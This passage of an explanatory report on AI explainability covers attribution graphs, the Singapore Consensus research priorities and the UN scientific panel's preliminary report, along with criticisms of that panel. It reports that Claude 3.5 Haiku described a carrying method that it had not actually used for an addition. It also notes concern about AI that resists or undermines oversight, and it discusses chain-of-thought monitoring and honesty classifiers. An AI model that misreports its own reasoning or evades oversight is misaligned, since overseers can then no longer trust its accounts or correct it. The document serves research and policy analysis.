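1. Train a second network to imitate part of the original, using millions of possible features of which only a few are active at a time.
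2. Label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.
3. Run one prompt, and add correction terms so that the imitation gives exactly the original's output for that prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and drop the weak links.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

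The calculation in step 4 is simple because the researchers hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words to draw on. Each contribution is then just a product:

$$\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } t = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active feature *s* is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature *t*. If a feature for "large debts" had an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a feature for "say refuse", it would contribute 1.2.

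*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then tested the prediction.

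Researchers can also use the method to check a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not how it had done the sum.

Like LIME, the graphs explain a model through an imitation that may not match it. In an 18-layer research model, the best imitation predicted the same next word as the original for only about half of a varied set of prompts. The correction terms in step 3 fill such gaps, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph showed only part of the computation. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. The graphs also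 don't explain why the model paid attention to some words and not others, because the method holds attention fixed.

A loan file with several pages of statements would be far harder to analyze. Attribution graphs let researchers study more than the interim report had described, but in 2025 researchers were still far from being able to use them to explain thousands of loan decisions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, is similarly cautious. It concludes that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, work less well when conditions change, and are hard to apply to the largest models. Researchers also measure success in incompatible ways, so the review proposes testing all methods on the same five qualities: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people understand the results. A common test like this would help supervisors,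 who have no agreed way to score explanations.

The review treats interpretability as one layer of protection among several, which is sensible for now. An explanation that is right for a quarter of prompts can help an engineer look for faults, but a bank couldn't use it to justify each of its refusals.

### The Singapore Consensus on what to research

The International AI Safety Report describes what scientists know, while the Singapore Consensus covers what they should study next. More than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries contributed to the latest version of the Consensus. They took part as individuals, so the document doesn't bind their employers or governments.

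*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates three lines of work. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model represents concepts internally, which might let researchers find and alter representations such as those behind deception. Explainability, in a narrower sense than in this report, links a model's behaviour to features of its input, as SHAP does. The third traces behaviour to particular training examples.

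Tracing training data would show where a model learned a behavior, which SHAP and attribution graphs don't. If a bank's model gave self-employed applicants low scores, SHAP might show that their job status lowered the score. Training-data methods might show that the model had learned this pattern from a collection of old loan files, which the bank could then remove. The 2025 text lists making these methods more efficient and easier to scale as an open problem.

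It also sets interpretability the demanding target of finding flaws better than "black-box baselines", which are methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. This is a good target, because an impressive picture of a model's internals has little practical value if asking the model a few hundred questions would reveal the same flaw with less work.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026), whose lead writers included Casper and Mindermann, reflects a year of more frequent incidents. The 2025 version grouped research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The new version adds societal resilience as a fourth area, on the grounds that societies have to prepare for failures as well as try to prevent harm.

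The executive summary identifies three urgent subjects: growing misuse, models that anyone can download, and AI that resists or undermines oversight. Explanation matters most for the last of these. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand both the overseeing AI and the system it is meant to check. For example, if a bank used one language model to review the refusals of another, its staff would have to explain two opaque models.

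A companion document sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which use software tools to act on a user's behalf. The principles include legibility, auditability and human oversight. They reflect a change in what needs explaining. A scoring model makes one decision, whereas an agent may take hundreds of small steps, such as opening files and sending messages. Investigators will want to know which step went wrong. Records of the steps can provide much of this information even when nobody can explain the model.

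Casper and Mindermann also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had used them. Better research will therefore help less than it could unless companies have a reason to apply it.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing body of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. The report is meant to give governments evidence without telling them what to do, and it does not cover military AI.

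The panel's most direct finding on explanation is that many systems that make decisions about people are not transparent or explainable enough, which makes it harder to hold developers and users of AI legally accountable and to give people effective remedies when a system violates their rights. The panel doesn't estimate how often this happens. The case of the Austrian customer who spent more than five years trying to learn why a phone company had refused her illustrates the problem.

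The panel also finds that task-specific AI is easier to govern in high-stakes uses than general-purpose AI. A system that only diagnoses one disease fits existing medical device rules. The panel considers general-purpose models better suited to reducing paperwork and wants guardrails against their accidental clinical use, since about one in four chatbot conversations already touches on health.

Narrow AI systems are easier to govern than general-purpose ones, but not necessarily easier to explain. A deep network that only reads chest X-rays is as much a black box as one that also generates text. But testers know what to test in a narrow system, so validation can make up for some of the missing explanation, as WHO's working group suggested in 2023. A bank could follow the same logic by using a readable scoring model to make lending decisions and a language model only to write the letters explaining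 them. Checking that a letter gives the right debt figure is much easier than finding out why a language model refused someone a loan.

The panel expects interpretability to become more important in the search for hidden dangerous behaviour, and describes two approaches. One is monitoring a model's chain of thought, which the panel calls promising provided that the reasoning is faithful and people can read it. The Anthropic experiments suggest that this condition is hard to meet. The other is training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to judge, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators could use such a classifier on a company's private model only if the company gave them much deeper access than they usually have.

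The panel also points out that producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text, which helps explain why a chatbot's reasons can be so convincing. Changing the name in a true sentence about someone leaves the grammar intact but may make the sentence false. Similarly, "We refused the loan because of your debts" and "We refused the loan because of your income" are equally fluent, and a model can write either one regardless of what caused the refusal.

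In its outline of possible futures, the panel places early AI agents that handle real-world tasks in the short term. It places "mature interpretability tools" in the medium term, without giving dates. By this outline, agents will be acting for people before anyone has mature tools for understanding the models that run them.

The safety report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN report agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent. Bengio chairs the safety report, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and co-chairs the UN panel. At least four other members of the panel have helped write or advise on the safety reports, and the panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition. Such overlap is normal in a specialised field, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached it.

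### Objections to the panel

Within days of the preliminary report's publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders but not the amounts or conditions of the funding. The funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. The panel also published no declarations of its members' interests, which the World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency require of their experts.

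Tucker and colleagues say plainly that this isn't evidence of undue influence. They add that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems and then relies heavily on evidence from developers. They also object that it presents a broad consensus where its mandate asks it to record disagreements. (Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article has received grants from Omidyar, both of which the article discloses.)

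According to the report, the panel had full discretion over the content, its members don't represent governments, and no member has to endorse every point. This addresses who controlled the text, but not the members' interests or the conditions attached to the money. The objection about disagreement is especially relevant to explaining AI decisions. Bengio and colleagues wrote that experts are divided over interpretability, while the panel lists mature tools as a future development without mentioning the dispute. The panel could correct this in its next annual report, which will inform a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

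In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or objectives. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped that phrase in 2023, but the EU's AI Act still describes systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Salvaggio argues that governments that adopt language like the panel's may overlook the people responsible.

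The panel does mention those people elsewhere. In discussing how AI influences public opinion, it describes design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm, in a sentence that Salvaggio quotes with approval. The criticism is therefore stronger against the definition than against the report as a whole.

It also applies to explanations. The applicant with a score of 0.35 was refused partly because of £15,000 of debt and partly because someone at the bank had set the cut-off at 0.50. SHAP, an attribution graph or a perfectly faithful chain of thought could account for the score, but the bank would still have to explain why it chose that cut-off.
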